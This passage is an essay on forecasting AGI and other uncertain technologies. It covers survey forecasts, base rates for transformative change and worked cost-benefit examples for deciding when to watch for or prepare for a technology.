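The experts' dates don't show whether they doubt that AGI will ever arrive or only that it will arrive soon. A forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive eventually, and who expects a constant hazard rate of 2.2% a year, would also give an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, this forecaster's quarter, half and three-quarter points fall in 2037, 2050 and 2068, close to the median expert's 2039, 2050 and 2065. But someone who gave a 20% probability to AGI never arriving, and expected any arrival to come around the middle of the century,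 could give the same answers as the experts. If AGI had still not arrived by 2100, these two forecasters would disagree completely about what to expect next.

Asking forecasters "If it has not happened by 2100, how likely is it ever to happen?" would help separate doubt about whether a technology will arrive from doubt about when. Forecasters would probably find the question strange, and nobody could score the answers for a very long time, but it would still be worth asking about any technology whose effects matter beyond 2100.

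### Electricity, agriculture and AI

The same survey included a question about how large AI's effects would be by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

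| Level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8, comparable to electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, comparable to agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, comparable to the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The average expected level had risen since the first survey, nine months earlier. Among people who answered both surveys, it rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

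Experts thus gave a 35% chance that AI would have an effect at least as large as agriculture's within about 14 years. Historical base rates give a much lower starting probability, and the evidence about AI would have to be strong enough to close that gap. The rates below come from the record of farming and industry, and from economic growth of 3.1% a year.

| Measure of exposure | Chance of a transformative change in 14 years | How much the evidence must multiply the odds to reach 35% |
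|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since farming began | 0.2% | 230 |
| Doublings of world output | 4.5% | 12 |
| Years lived by all people since farming began | 16% | 3 |

Someone who counts calendar years needs very strong evidence to agree with the experts, while someone who counts years lived needs only modest evidence. Much of the disagreement about whether such forecasts are extravagant may therefore come from this choice of measure, which people seldom state. The comparison with agriculture is loose, because agriculture took thousands of years to reach its full effect and the scale has no test for what counts as comparable. A panellist who chose level 9 may have meant that AI would be as important as farming, without expecting most people to change their work by 2040.

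### Ignoring, watching or preparing

To decide what to do about an uncertain technology, people need to know how likely it is, how much harm being unprepared would cause, what preparing would require, and whether warning signs would appear early enough to act on.

Ignoring a technology makes sense when watching for it costs more than it is worth. Suppose an agency would lose $1 billion if the technology caught it unprepared, and could avoid the loss by spending $100,000 a year on watching for signs. Watching is worthwhile as long as the chance of arrival is above one in 10,000 a year. The chance of a perpetual motion machine is far below that threshold, and so is the chance of anything with an expected wait of a million years. Lars's yearly chance of about one in 300 stays above the threshold, while Nora's falls below it after about 66 years without success.

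Watching for signs of a technology helps only if they appear early enough. Davidson points out that clear signs would appear long before a large civilisation on Mars, so forecasting when the signs will appear would be more useful than forecasting when the civilisation will. The signs to look for depend on the doubt, so Nora would look for a prototype and Lars for faster progress or larger budgets. Writing down the signs beforehand, along with what each should trigger, helps because a sign is easy to explain away after it appears.

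Mathematicians had some notice, but not much. As djbinder recalls, the big news in mid-2025 was that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved 16 months later. A journal that needed a year to change how it checks proofs could have waited for the first event and still been ready for the second, but a university that trains research students over four or five years could not have.

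If preparing takes longer than the warning signs allow, waiting for them means starting too late. Suppose preparing takes 20 years, signs would appear five years before the technology, and an unprepared arrival would again cost $1 billion. Work that starts today helps only if the technology arrives more than 20 years from now. Nora and Lars both see an 8% chance of arrival within 25 years, but Nora thinks that if the technology ever arrives, it will probably do so before the work is finished. If both discount future losses by 3% a year, the protection is worth about $10 million to her and about $51 million to him.

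A $20 million programme would therefore be a poor investment for Nora but a good one for Lars, even though only he expects the technology to take centuries. He should not delay it, because waiting a year would save him about $0.6 million in interest but lose him about $1.7 million in protection.
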